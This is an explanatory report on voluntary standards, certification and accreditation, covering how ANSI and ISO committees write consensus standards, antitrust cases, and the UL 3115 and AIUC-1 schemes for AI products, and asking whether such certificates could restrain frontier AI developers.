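# Voluntary certification standards for emerging technology, and whether they can restrain frontier AI developers

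## What standards, certificates and accreditation are

A standard is a written set of criteria for judging a product, process or organisation. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that something meets a named standard. Private organisations write many of the standards in use, and companies in many industries pay for certificates that the law doesn't require. As of late 2026, UL Solutions, an American testing and certification company, certifies some AI products against criteria called UL 3115, and committees are drafting standards for the companies that train the most capable models. Whether such certificates could make one of those companies delay or change a release, despite pressure from rivals, customers and investors to go ahead, depends largely on what a certificate covers and what a certifier can do to a company that falls short.

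### Standards, audits and certificates

The technical name for the whole activity is conformity assessment, which means showing that a thing fulfils specified requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define its vocabulary in standard 17000 (ISO/IEC, 2020). *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses water pipes to explain two kinds of standard (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018). A performance standard may set the pressure that a pipe must withstand and a test for it, leaving the manufacturer to choose the material and diameter. A design standard might require copper of a given gauge, which would rule out steel pipes however strong they were. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible, because they leave more room for innovation.

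They also warn that a standard can cover too little. If the aim is an electrically safe coffee pot, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is inadequate. A certificate against that standard could be accurate and still be of very little use to the pot's owner.

Formally, a standard is a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus. In practice, this means a committee approves it under a published procedure. Certifiers also use criteria that no such committee has approved, such as UL 3115, so anyone reading a certificate needs to know which document it is based on.

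Before anyone can state that a product meets a standard, someone has to gather evidence. A laboratory tests samples. An inspector examines a product or an installation, often using some professional judgement. An auditor uses records and statements of fact to establish how far a company meets the requirements. Carnahan and Phelps distinguish this work from attestation, the formal statement someone issues after reviewing the evidence. A company can therefore commission an audit and receive no certificate, either because it fell short or because nobody had set a pass mark.

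NIST classifies assessors by their role in a sale. The first party is generally the supplier, and the second party is the purchaser or user. The third party is independent of both and, in the words of an archived guide, *Learn the Basics*, "has no interest in transactions between the two parties". A coffee-pot maker that vouches for its own pots issues a supplier's declaration of conformity, which is first-party assessment. A hotel chain that tests a batch before buying it carries out second-party assessment. Only a third party can certify, according to *Conformity assessment approaches*, a table from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Companies sometimes announce that they have certified themselves, but the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) rejects the idea in a 2017 notice titled *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing*.

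An independent certifier may still be incompetent, so accreditation formally checks that a certifier is competent and impartial. An independent accreditation body does this, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*, which adds that ISO itself neither certifies companies nor accredits certifiers. Product certifiers work to a standard called ISO/IEC 17065, and accreditation bodies work to ISO/IEC 17011. According to Carnahan and Phelps, an accreditation body attests to its own compliance with that standard, although similar bodies may examine one another. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* reports that since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, has managed the international agreements by which accreditation bodies recognise each other's work. Not every American certifier has to be accredited. According to ANSI's *U.S. Conformity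 Assessment System*, whether a certifier needs accreditation depends on what its clients want.

### One coffee maker, from rule to mark

An electric coffee maker bound for American shops illustrates how standards and certification work together. A committee under a standards body, such as UL Standards & Engagement, has written the safety standard. UL Solutions, a separate company in the same family, acts as laboratory, certifier and inspector. Its guide for manufacturers, *FUStart* (2023), sets out the steps. The manufacturer submits the product, and engineers test and inspect it against the requirements. UL Solutions then issues a procedure that describes the authorised construction and names the factories that may apply the UL Mark, its registered symbol. If a factory is new to the list, a field engineer inspects the first production run there, and the manufacturer may not ship marked products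 until that inspection has succeeded. The manufacturer can then mould, stamp or print the mark on each coffee maker, using artwork that UL Solutions has approved.

Inspectors keep returning to the factory to confirm that it is still making the product the laboratory examined, according to UL Solutions' *Follow-Up Services*. For electrical appliances, the visits are normally unannounced and usually happen at least four times a year. The engineer picks samples at random, checks the test records and may watch the manufacturer's own tests, according to UL Solutions' *UL Mark Surveillance requirements* (2023). On one visit UL Solutions has described, an engineer inspected nine products at a control-panel factory in Illinois. Staff opened the panels for him because the rules forbid him to take them apart himself.

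An engineer who finds a departure from the procedure writes a variation notice. The manufacturer can then correct the products, scrap them, or remove the UL Mark from them. Removing the mark is acceptable to UL Solutions, whose power is limited to withholding the mark it owns. The manufacturer can still sell the coffee maker without the mark, unless a law or contract prevents it.

A manufacturer that wants to keep producing an altered version of its product must also submit the change to the certifier for evaluation. If it ships the altered version during the review, it does so at its own risk. This arrangement suits products that change little between the certifier's visits.

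The manufacturer pays for most of this. According to ANSI, the party that has to demonstrate compliance usually bears the cost in the United States, except where a government agency runs its own programme on public money. The company under examination therefore pays the certifier directly, while shoppers who rely on the mark do not. The rules of certification still require the certifier's decisions to be free of commercial and financial pressure.

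The mark on the coffee maker is based on a product standard, which sets requirements for the thing sold. The same factory may hold a certificate to ISO 9001, on quality management, or ISO 27001, on information security. These are management-system standards, which set requirements for how an organisation runs its work. The certifier compares the company's written policies with the standard, audits whether staff follow them, and repeats the audit periodically. It does not need to test the product, so a factory that passes can still make a badly designed appliance. Similarly, a management-system certificate could confirm that an AI company assesses risks before each release and records who approved it, without setting any limit on what the model can do.

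### Three senses of "voluntary"

People who call a certificate voluntary may mean that no statute or regulation requires it, that no customer makes it a condition of buying, or that a company loses nothing by giving it up.

Buyers can make a certificate commercially necessary even when no law requires it. Suppose three retail chains sell 90% of the country's coffee makers, and each chain's purchase contract demands a safety mark from an accredited certifier. A manufacturer without the mark can still sell its coffee maker lawfully, but it can reach only the remaining 10% of the market. This kind of commercial pressure is common. ISO notes that certification is a legal or contractual requirement in some industries, and ANSI notes that marketplace demand determines how much assessment a voluntary standard attracts.

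If the chains drop the clause, no customer requires the certificate any longer and it becomes voluntary in trade. But leaving still has drawbacks that may make the manufacturer hesitate. It has printed the mark on its boxes for ten years, a competitor's boxes still carry it, and a trade journalist will want to know which test the new model failed.

If a company loses nothing by giving up its certificate, the certifier cannot hold it to any requirement it would rather not meet. A test may still change the company's conduct by revealing a fault it did not know about, but only if the company already wants to fix such faults.

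### Frontier AI developers and the test of restraint

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California defines the term legally in SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk from AI that took effect in January 2026. The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual gross revenues above $500 million.

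The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis from shortly before the bill became law, gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The bill did not require third-party certificates for risks this large, though one might have expected it to, since Carnahan and Phelps associate a supplier's own declaration with products whose failure would do little harm, or with markets where penalties and recalls work well. Large developers must instead publish a framework describing, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and how they use third parties to assess risk. The committee noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for these disclosures, and that amendments had removed an earlier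 requirement for independent audits from 2030.

In late 2026, the main companies in question are the six that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, while accounts from December name SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of xAI. Nvidia differs from the others because it is primarily a chipmaker. All six are American, so a scheme limited to the signatories would not cover foreign rivals.

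On 3 December the six companies and the administration settled dates for carrying out the accord. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have promised an audit, but the reported commitments include no certificate and no outside standard for the auditor to apply. Although the pledges are voluntary in law, it is much less clear whether a signatory could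 withdraw without consequences, since the White House itself published them.

A certificate restrains a developer only if it changes what the developer would otherwise have built, released or postponed. For example, a company might plan to release a model on 1 March. If a certifier examines the model in February, finds only problems the company has already dealt with, and issues the certificate, customers may have learned something useful, but the certificate hasn't restrained the company because neither the model nor the release date has changed. If the certifier instead finds a safeguard that fails in several languages, the company might spend three weeks repairing it because a large customer's contract depends on the certificate. The certificate has then modestly restrained the company, which would otherwise have released the model without fixing it. If the company releases the model on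 1 March without a certificate, it hasn't been restrained, even if the certifier's work was flawless.

This test looks only at conduct and leaves open whether the change did any good. A certificate that delayed a harmless model for a month would pass without making anyone safer. The test is also hard to apply because nobody can observe the release that would have happened otherwise. The evidence has to be indirect, such as a launch date that moved after an examiner's finding, a withdrawn feature, or an internal plan written before the certifier became involved. Comparing companies that joined a scheme with similar companies that stayed out can also help, but careful companies are probably the most likely to join, and they might have behaved just as well without it.

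## How a committee writes a consensus standard

A certifier can hold a company only to what the standard requires, so the people who write the standard determine how strict certification can be. Companies that will later apply for certificates often have staff on the writing committees. Yates and Murphy trace voluntary standards committees to the engineering societies of the late nineteenth century. ANSI, ISO and similar organisations later built on the same method.

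ANSI accredits other organisations to develop standards, and it approves their documents as American National Standards if the organisations have followed its *Essential Requirements*. The current edition is ANSI (2025), and ANSI (2026) gave accredited developers until 9 March to confirm that they complied with it. ISO and IEC set out their procedures in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. The latest edition, ISO/IEC (2026), is the first full set of procedures that the two organisations share. It took effect on 5 October 2026, according to a circular from ISO (2026).

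The voting members of an American committee are companies, agencies, associations and individuals with a stake in the subject. In ISO, countries vote, each through a single national standards body. An American manufacturer that wants to change an ISO draft therefore has to persuade the American body or get one of its engineers into the drafting group.

### From proposal to working draft

An American standards developer first announces its project in *Standards Action*, ANSI's bulletin. Anyone may comment for 30 days. If a commenter argues that the project duplicates or conflicts with an existing American standard, the developer must try to bring the interested groups together within the next 90 days to discuss whether the project is needed. The developer can go ahead whatever the discussion concludes. It must open participation to everyone with a direct and material interest, and it may not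 make a vote conditional on joining any organisation.

In ISO, a new standard can be proposed by a national body, a committee, certain outside organisations with official links to the committee, or ISO's own management, but not by a company in its own name. The countries that have signed up to work actively on the committee, known as participating members, then vote. The project needs the support of two-thirds of those voting. At least four participating members must also promise to supply experts, or five if the committee has 17 or more participating members.

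| ISO stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | No separate limit |
| Committee | Committee members comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks |
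| Publication | ISO or IEC corrects errors and publishes | Within 6 weeks |

The working group does most of the writing. Its members act in a personal capacity, even though a country appointed them, and they work by consensus rather than by formal votes. Much of the argument is over whether to write "shall", which marks a requirement, or "should", which marks a recommendation. If a draft reads "the developer shall postpone release until it has repaired the fault", a certifier could refuse a certificate to a company that released anyway. If the group changes "shall" to "should", the certifier can at most note that the company did not follow a recommendation. ANSI treats this edit as a substantive change, and a standards body that makes it after public comment has to announce the change for comment again.

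Outsiders will find it hard to learn who asked for such an edit in an ISO group, because ISO and IEC keep journalists out of meetings and forbid participants to comment publicly on what others said there.

After the working group finishes, the committee's members send in comments, and the committee must respond to each one. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide which interests count as important. They must hear opponents who persist and try in good faith to resolve the dispute, but opponents have no veto. If three independent researchers in a group of forty object for two years to a weak testing clause, the leaders may record the objection and move on. Under ANSI's similar definition, consensus requires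 substantial agreement among the interested parties, meaning more than a simple majority but not necessarily everyone, and an effort to resolve every objection.

### Members, interests and money

ANSI sorts voters into interest categories to try to keep any one group from controlling a committee. Standards developers must consider at least three categories: producers, users and general interest. On a coffee-maker committee, an appliance company would be a producer, a hotel chain would be a user, and a university engineer might fall under general interest. A member's category usually depends on the business of the employer or sponsor they represent, so a professor paid to represent an appliance company would normally count as a producer.

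By ANSI's historical criteria, no interest category, such as producers, should hold more than one-third of the seats on a committee that writes a safety standard, or a majority on a committee that writes any other standard. On a committee of 24, producers could therefore hold up to eight seats in the first case and twelve in the second. If the organization developing an AI standard classified it as a management standard rather than a safety standard, AI companies could fill half the committee instead of a third.

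These limits are weaker than they look, because a united third of the committee needs very little help to block a draft, although it can't come close to passing one alone. ANSI's example of an acceptable voting rule requires a majority of the committee to vote and at least two-thirds of those voting to approve, not counting abstentions. On a committee of 24, if eight producers vote against a safety standard and the other sixteen members vote for it, it passes with exactly two-thirds. If one of the sixteen abstains, support falls to 15 out of 23, or 65%, and the standard fails.

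The limits are also not absolute. If a committee is out of balance, the standards developer must reach out to the missing groups, but ANSI does not require it to stop work until they join. Nobody checks whether one interest dominates the process unless an interested party complains in writing.

ISO and IEC leave each country to balance the relevant interests. Its national body is supposed to take account of them all before it votes, and the international committee has no quota for users or researchers. Non-profit organisations can obtain official liaison status, which lets them comment but not vote. One category of liaison also lets them appoint experts to working groups.

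Money affects attendance more than either set of rules does. Employers or sponsors generally pay for members' time and travel. ISO and IEC forbid meeting hosts to charge a participation fee, and ANSI forbids undue financial barriers, but someone still has to pay an engineer's salary for a week at a free meeting. ISO and IEC start new work only if enough interested parties are ready to commit staff and funds.

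Manufacturers can justify the cost of attending committee meetings more easily than consumers or researchers can. If a committee required an extra $2 part in coffee makers, a company that sells 500,000 of them a year would spend another $1 million a year, so sending an engineer to every meeting is cheap by comparison. A household that would be safer with the part buys one coffee maker and has never heard of the committee. A university researcher may care more than either, but has to find a grant for the travel and gets little academic credit for helping to write a standard.

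In *Standard Setting Committees*, the economist Timothy Simcoe (2010) measured how participation in a standards body changed as its technology became profitable. He studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its early members were mostly academic and government researchers. Judging by the email addresses on its committees' mailing lists, people from private companies made up about half of participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. The IETF is open to anyone, so companies could outnumber the researchers without excluding them.

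### A ballot that fails with 68% support

Once an ISO committee has consensus on its draft, every national body may vote on it, including those that took no part in the committee. The draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions don't count.

Suppose 24 participating members respond, and no other country does. Fifteen vote for the draft, seven vote against and two abstain. That leaves 22 votes:

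- In favour: 15 ÷ 22 = 68.2%, which passes the two-thirds test.
- Against: 7 ÷ 22 = 31.8%, which fails the one-quarter test.

The draft fails, and it would have failed even if both abstainers had voted for it, because 7 votes against out of 24 is 29%. When only participating members vote, the second test is always the harder one, so a draft needs 75% support.

A draft with 15 votes in favour and seven against fails, because no more than 25% of the votes can be negative. It can still pass if six national bodies from outside the committee vote in favour, since the seven negatives are then exactly 25% of 28 votes. Negative votes also count only if they come with technical comments. If two of the original seven objectors give no technical reasons, the tally becomes 15 to 5, the negatives are again exactly 25%, and the draft passes.

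If the draft fails, the chair can put a revised version to another eight-week vote or send it back to the committee for comments. The chair can also turn it into a technical specification, a less settled kind of document, or cancel the project if the committee agrees. Under ANSI's example rule, the same 15 votes to 7 would have been enough to pass the draft, but an American standards developer would still have had to deal with the seven objections.

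### Objections, appeals and revision

A draft American standard goes out for public comment, and the standards developer must try to resolve every relevant objection, whether it comes from a committee member or the public. The developer writes to each objector to explain what it decided and why. If the objector isn't satisfied, the developer sends the objection to the whole committee so that members can reconsider their votes. This is probably the best opportunity the procedure gives a researcher without a committee seat to put an argument before the voters, although they don't have to agree with it.

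An objector who is directly affected may then appeal to the standards developer, usually on the ground that it broke its own procedures. The developer has to finish hearing such appeals before it asks ANSI for final approval, so an appeal can hold up the standard. At ISO and IEC, by contrast, only national bodies can appeal, they must do so within eight weeks, and work on the draft continues through the approval stage in the meantime.

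ANSI's Board of Standards Review examines the record of most American standards before approving them. It mainly checks whether the standard's developer followed due process, but it must also reject a standard that is against the public interest or contains unfair provisions. A standard may require an independent certifier for reasons of health, safety or the environment, but it may not name the firm. The standard's developer has six months after approval to publish.

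The committee then has to keep the standard up to date. Under the usual arrangement, it revises or reaffirms an American standard within five years, and approval lapses after ten if it has done neither. It may instead choose continuous maintenance, which lets anyone propose a change at any time and has the committee consider proposals on a published schedule. For a first edition, ISO and IEC give the committee at most five years to decide whether to keep, change or withdraw the standard. Later confirmations can last up to twelve years. Committees may start a revision early, but it goes through most of the same stages as the original.

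### How long it takes

The 2026 ISO/IEC rules cancel any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months of entering the committee's work programme. A committee writing an international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months, and it may spend up to 24 months on preliminary work before the project enters the programme. A project that enters in December 2026 could therefore take until December 2030 to reach its final vote, and its sponsors might have begun work in December 2024.

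Voting and commenting take up little of this time. If each happens only once, the proposal vote, committee comments, enquiry vote and final vote take 38 weeks in total at their normal lengths. Between registration and the approval stage, members might have a draft out for comment or vote for only 20 of the 156 weeks available. The committee spends the rest writing, waiting for meetings and working through comments. A failed vote adds another round. Shorter ballots would therefore do little to speed up a committee whose members disagree about the content.

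Simcoe (2012) tried to measure how much of the delay comes from conflicts over who would gain from a standard. The data cover 3,521 drafts submitted to IETF committees between 1993 and 2003. Drafts that became standards took 774 days on average, or a little over two years. The process slowed over the period, which Simcoe links to these conflicts.

Simcoe measures commercial interest by the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on a committee's mailing list that belonged to companies in the year before a draft appeared. Commercial committees might be slow for other reasons, such as harder technology, so Simcoe compares standards with IETF documents that offer information or describe experiments but are not endorsed as standards. These documents go through the same publication process, often in the same committees, but companies have less reason to fight over them. If commercial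 committees were slow only because their technology was hard, both kinds of document should have taken longer.

Only the standards slowed down as company participation rose. In the main estimate, each additional percentage point of participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Company participation grew by about 30 points, which implies roughly 234 extra days. When Simcoe compared documents within the same committee, the effect was smaller but still clear, at 5.4 days per point. The effect was largest in areas such as applications, where companies were bringing out new products fastest.

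In Simcoe's model, some delay is useful because the technology improves while the committee argues. Delay becomes wasteful when members hold out for their own design after waiting has stopped being worthwhile for the group as a whole. Commercial conflict explained only part of the slowdown, since publication times rose by about 49 days a year for standards but also by 31 days a year for the other documents. The IETF has since become slower still. The median time to publish one of its documents rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2022, although the documents had not grown much longer (Perkins, 2024). Perkins offers two possible explanations, accumulated complexity and the natural ageing of a mature field.

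These are compatibility standards, which limits how far the result applies to safety standards. Two companies that disagree about how computers should exchange messages still both want a shared method, so each loses something while the committee argues. A company facing a costly safety requirement may prefer to have no standard at all. If so, it benefits from delay, and holding out takes only an engineer's time. Safety committees may therefore be slower, but Simcoe's data cannot show whether they are.

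ANSI allows a faster route in limited circumstances. A standards developer can issue a provisional standard after a ballot of as little as two weeks if two-thirds approve, without having to resolve comments or hear an appeal first. It must start the full procedure within 45 days, and the provisional version expires after two years at most. Certifiers can also write criteria themselves, as UL Solutions does with its outlines of investigation. Both routes save time by giving outsiders fewer chances to object.

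### Choosing a friendlier body

A company that dislikes one committee's demands can sometimes take its proposal to another. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes that choice. In the model, a sponsor first chooses a certifier, which can be a standards body. Some certifiers give more weight to the sponsor's interests, and others give more to quality for users. The certifier studies the proposal and endorses it, refuses, or asks for changes. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A certifier that gives more weight to users is more likely to refuse, but its approval persuades more of them.

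An example with invented numbers shows how the sponsor weighs the two. A product's hidden quality is equally likely to be any value between −10 and +10. Users cannot see it, but they know how strict each certifier is. They adopt a product if its visible appeal plus the average quality of everything the certifier approves is at least zero.

The sponsor goes to the most lenient certifier whose approval will still persuade users to adopt the product. If the product's visible appeal is +2, that certifier can approve everything, because the average quality is then zero and the total is +2. If the appeal is −3, the average quality of approved products must be at least 3 for users to adopt. A certifier that rejects everything below −4 achieves that, since the average of −4 and 10 is 3, and the sponsor has a 70% chance of approval. If the appeal is −6, the certifier has to reject everything below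 2, and the chance of approval drops to 40%.

The model therefore predicts that sponsors with attractive products will choose friendly bodies and make few concessions. This is not necessarily bad for users, who would have wanted the product anyway. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on the private choice when a standard is only mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes the outcome worse when it is very attractive. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, which Chiao wrote with Lerner and Tirole, found that standards bodies more oriented towards sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them, which is consistent with the model. The relationship was weaker where sponsors had only a few bodies to choose from.

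In this model, the risk that users will not adopt keeps the sponsor honest. People who neither buy nor sell have no such influence. If customers badly want a powerful AI model and most of the danger falls on other people, its developer can choose a lenient body and lose few sales. To prevent this, customers would have to care about harm to third parties, or someone else would have to restrict the developer's choice of body.

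### Two Supreme Court cases

Competitors who meet to write rules for their own market risk breaking American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. ANSI requires its standards developers to obey that law. Two US Supreme Court decisions show what can go wrong inside a committee.

The first, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), concerned a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market, but Hydrolevel, a small competitor whose version had a short time delay, had won over an important customer. One of McDonnell & Miller's executives was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for an insurance company, helped plan a letter asking the society whether the code allowed a time delay. The society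 passed the letter to the chairman, whose reply suggested that such a device might let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

The society argued that it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The Court still held it liable because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. Customers trusted the letter because it came from the society, and the society was in the best position to stop its officials from misusing its name. An organisation that lends its authority to industry volunteers therefore has a financial reason to watch them. ANSI's present rules require each standards developer to have a policy on interpretations and allow only the developer to issue official ones.

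*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) was a dispute over a vote on the National Fire Protection Association's model electrical code, which many American states and cities adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and asked the association to permit it in the 1981 edition. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal then needed only the approval of members at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. They spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, and directed the voters at the meeting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel companies, though they had got round its rules, had not broken them.

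Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, since so many governments copied the code. Antitrust law generally lets people lobby governments, even for selfish reasons. The Court refused to extend that protection to a company with a financial interest that had exercised decision-making power in a private association of market participants. It let Indian Head recover for the harm the code caused through its own influence on the market, apart from any government's adoption of it.

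Simcoe notes that Congress passed a law in 2004 that protects registered standards bodies from triple damages, but not the companies on their committees. In *Allied Tube*, the Court accepted that private standards can benefit competition when they reflect expert judgement on the merits and the procedure keeps interested members from biasing the result. Rival AI developers could write a demanding safety standard together under those conditions. But following the committee's rules would not protect them from liability if they packed it to keep a competitor's model off the market.

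## Certifying AI products before a consensus standard exists

A company with a new kind of product may want a certificate long before any committee has finished a standard for it. The certifier can turn the company away or write its own criteria. UL Solutions wrote its own for AI products and published them on 31 October 2025 as UL 3115, the Outline of Investigation for Safety of AI-Based Products. Three days later, it announced that it would certify products against them (UL Solutions, 2025). A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), has similarly written criteria called AIUC-1 for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools.

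### What an outline of investigation is

UL Solutions uses outlines of investigation to assess technologies that no UL standard covers. UL's *Product Glossary* describes them as non-consensus certification documents whose content belongs to UL LLC, part of UL Solutions. UL Solutions can issue an outline without a technical committee's consensus or an opportunity for appeal, both of which an ANSI/UL standard requires under UL Standards & Engagement's *ANSI Accredited Procedures* (2025).

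The launch announcement credits UL Solutions with developing UL 3115 and names no outside drafters. UL can circulate a draft outline as a proposal, according to the glossary, but the announcement doesn't mention a consultation. The outline does draw on some agreement reached by other bodies. According to UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*, it aligns with guidance from the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI and from the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering standards body. But UL Solutions chose which guidance to use, and a researcher who thought it had left out something important had no committee ballot in which to object.

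UL Solutions' *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026) give the certifier further discretion by letting it alone identify the requirements that apply to a product. If none exist, UL Solutions may write them, following the professional norms of certification bodies. An applicant with an unusual product could therefore pay to be assessed against criteria that UL Solutions has just written.

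An outline can later become the starting text for a consensus standard. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), an interview published on 14 May, the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said that something like UL 3115 might eventually become a UL standard. ULSE then arranged a kickoff meeting on 9 June for Technical Committee 3115 to work on a "Standard for Safety of AI-Based Products". A public notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, *UL 3115* (CPSC, 2026), listed the commission's staff as participants, which would give the committee some members with no product to sell. UL 3115 was still an outline in mid-July, according to UL Solutions' *What It Takes to Build Trustworthy AI in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026).

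If the committee seeks ANSI's approval for its text, members may tighten or loosen the requirements in the process. That could affect companies that already hold certificates, because when UL Solutions revises its requirements, it sets a date by which holders must stop using their old certificates, and it may ask them to pay for another assessment. Buyers will also have to check the date on a certificate, because "UL 3115" could mean the company's outline or, later, a committee's standard with the same number.

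### What an applicant submits and what the certificate covers

UL 3115 applies to customer-service products built on large language models, and also to AI that detects faults in machinery or adjusts a building's heating. If a company seeks certification for a chatbot that handles refund requests for online shops, UL Solutions and the company first agree on the chatbot's intended use and decide which requirements apply. Assessors then review the user interface, including any controls for overriding the AI, before moving on to the company's quality and risk management and its evidence on design, testing and cybersecurity.

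The company may have to supply design documents, development procedures and demonstrations, and open its code to review. It must let assessors visit relevant sites, sometimes unannounced, and copy records there. It must also direct its subcontractors to cooperate. That could be difficult if the chatbot runs on a model rented from a frontier developer, which has little reason to give a small chatbot company the model's training records.

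UL Solutions' technical requirements cover reliability, risk and quality management, and safety functions that depend on AI. Its ethical requirements cover bias and privacy, and its governance requirements cover data, documentation and management of the product over its life. The service page lists these topics without giving pass marks, so readers can't tell from it how much bias would disqualify a product.

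A UL 3115 certificate covers only the software the applicant submitted. A circuit breaker with a certified AI component would still have to meet the ordinary standard for circuit breakers. Assessors judge a specific product for its intended use, according to UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*. In this respect UL 3115 goes further than ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) disclaim any guarantee that a particular system is safe.

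The certificate lasts three years, with surveillance once a year, compared with the four or more visits a year usual for a coffee-maker factory. The surveillance is meant to confirm that the company has adequate processes for continuing to meet the requirements.

Software changes much faster than a coffee maker, and Slone said that certification applies to a specific version and use at a particular time. The contract therefore requires the holder to notify UL Solutions whenever it changes the product, and UL Solutions then decides whether to reassess it. If the chatbot company ships an update every week, it owes 156 notices over the life of the certificate. An unreported change makes the certificate invalid, but UL Solutions depends largely on the company to report its own changes.

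Certification holders must also report hazards to users and take corrective action to protect the public. UL Solutions caps its liability at the fees the customer has paid, so certifying a dangerous product would probably hurt its reputation more than its finances.

### Document review or testing?

At launch, UL Solutions described its service as testing and assessment. In May, Slone said that the company was delivering its AI services "entirely through document review; physical testing is not taking place". But later in the same interview, Slone said that UL Solutions tests how a system responds under different conditions.

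UL Solutions' two published case studies also describe checks beyond document review. *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells’ Data Center Energy Management System Control Component* lists product demonstrations, witnessed activities, stress testing, tests that Qcells ran itself, and an audit of whether Qcells followed its documented processes. *Advancing Trust in AI-Enabled Smart Building Operations*, on the company Omniconn, mentions "targeted technical examination" but does not describe what the examiners did.

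These accounts are compatible if "physical testing" means testing hardware in a UL laboratory, and if customers ran most of the software tests while UL staff watched or read the results. That is a guess, because UL Solutions hasn't explained the difference. The case studies are undated, so it's unclear from them whether the practice changed after May. In July, Jason Chan, a vice president at the company, told a forum in Seoul that UL 3115 is designed to evaluate how AI behaves in real-world operating conditions. The company's report of the talk doesn't mention new physical testing, so there is no clear evidence that UL Solutions has started it.

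Who runs the tests matters a good deal. Suppose the chatbot company tries 500 fraudulent refund requests and three succeed. A reviewer can check that the test plan was sensible and that the company fixed the three faults, but is unlikely to discover from the paperwork a kind of fraud that nobody at the company thought of trying. An outside tester with access to the chatbot might find it in an afternoon.

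### The Qcells and Omniconn certificates

UL Solutions issued its first AI safety certificate to Omniconn, a company in the United Arab Emirates, for version 4.0 of its building-management platform. It also certified software used in data centres from Qcells, an energy company. The UL 3115 service page describes both products as autonomous AI systems, which overstates how much they do on their own.

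The Qcells certificate covers one AI-based control component in the company's energy management system. The system uses weather forecasts, electricity prices and other data to plan a data centre's energy use, and operators approve each plan before it takes effect. UL Solutions reviewed the approval steps, the reasons recorded for each recommendation, and the operators' ability to undo a change.

A buyer can reasonably conclude that Qcells has these safeguards and that an outsider has examined the evidence for them. The certificate is much weaker evidence that the safeguards will work on a busy night. For example, an operator who has approved forty good plans in a row may not read the forty-first carefully. The certificate also does not cover the rest of the energy management system or the data centre itself.

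Omniconn's certificate is broader, because UL Solutions evaluated the platform as a whole. The platform connects heating and cooling equipment, sensors and fire panels. It might detect that the sunny side of an office is warming faster than usual and recommend more cooling, which staff can approve, alter or decline. It also coordinates fire-safety signals and starts some automated procedures, so a fault could affect safety as well as comfort. UL Solutions assessed the platform's reliability, cybersecurity and explanations, and whether staff could override it.

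Neither case study gives test results or describes a fault that UL Solutions found. The assessment did change some of Omniconn's internal practice by requiring it to document who was responsible for decisions about AI risk and how it told operators about the limits of its AI components. This was useful work that a busy engineering team might have put off. But the case study reports no delayed release or altered feature, so it isn't evidence that certification restrained the company. UL Solutions published both accounts to promote the service, and a customer might not have wanted it to publicise a serious fault.

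### AIUC-1 and repeated attacks

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, an article by the AI security company Mindgard. AIUC issues the AIUC-1 standard and updates it quarterly. More than 100 security executives from large companies contributed to it through a consortium. According to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium, the members include Salesforce, JP Morgan, Oracle and Databricks, and the standard has more than 50 safeguards in six areas.

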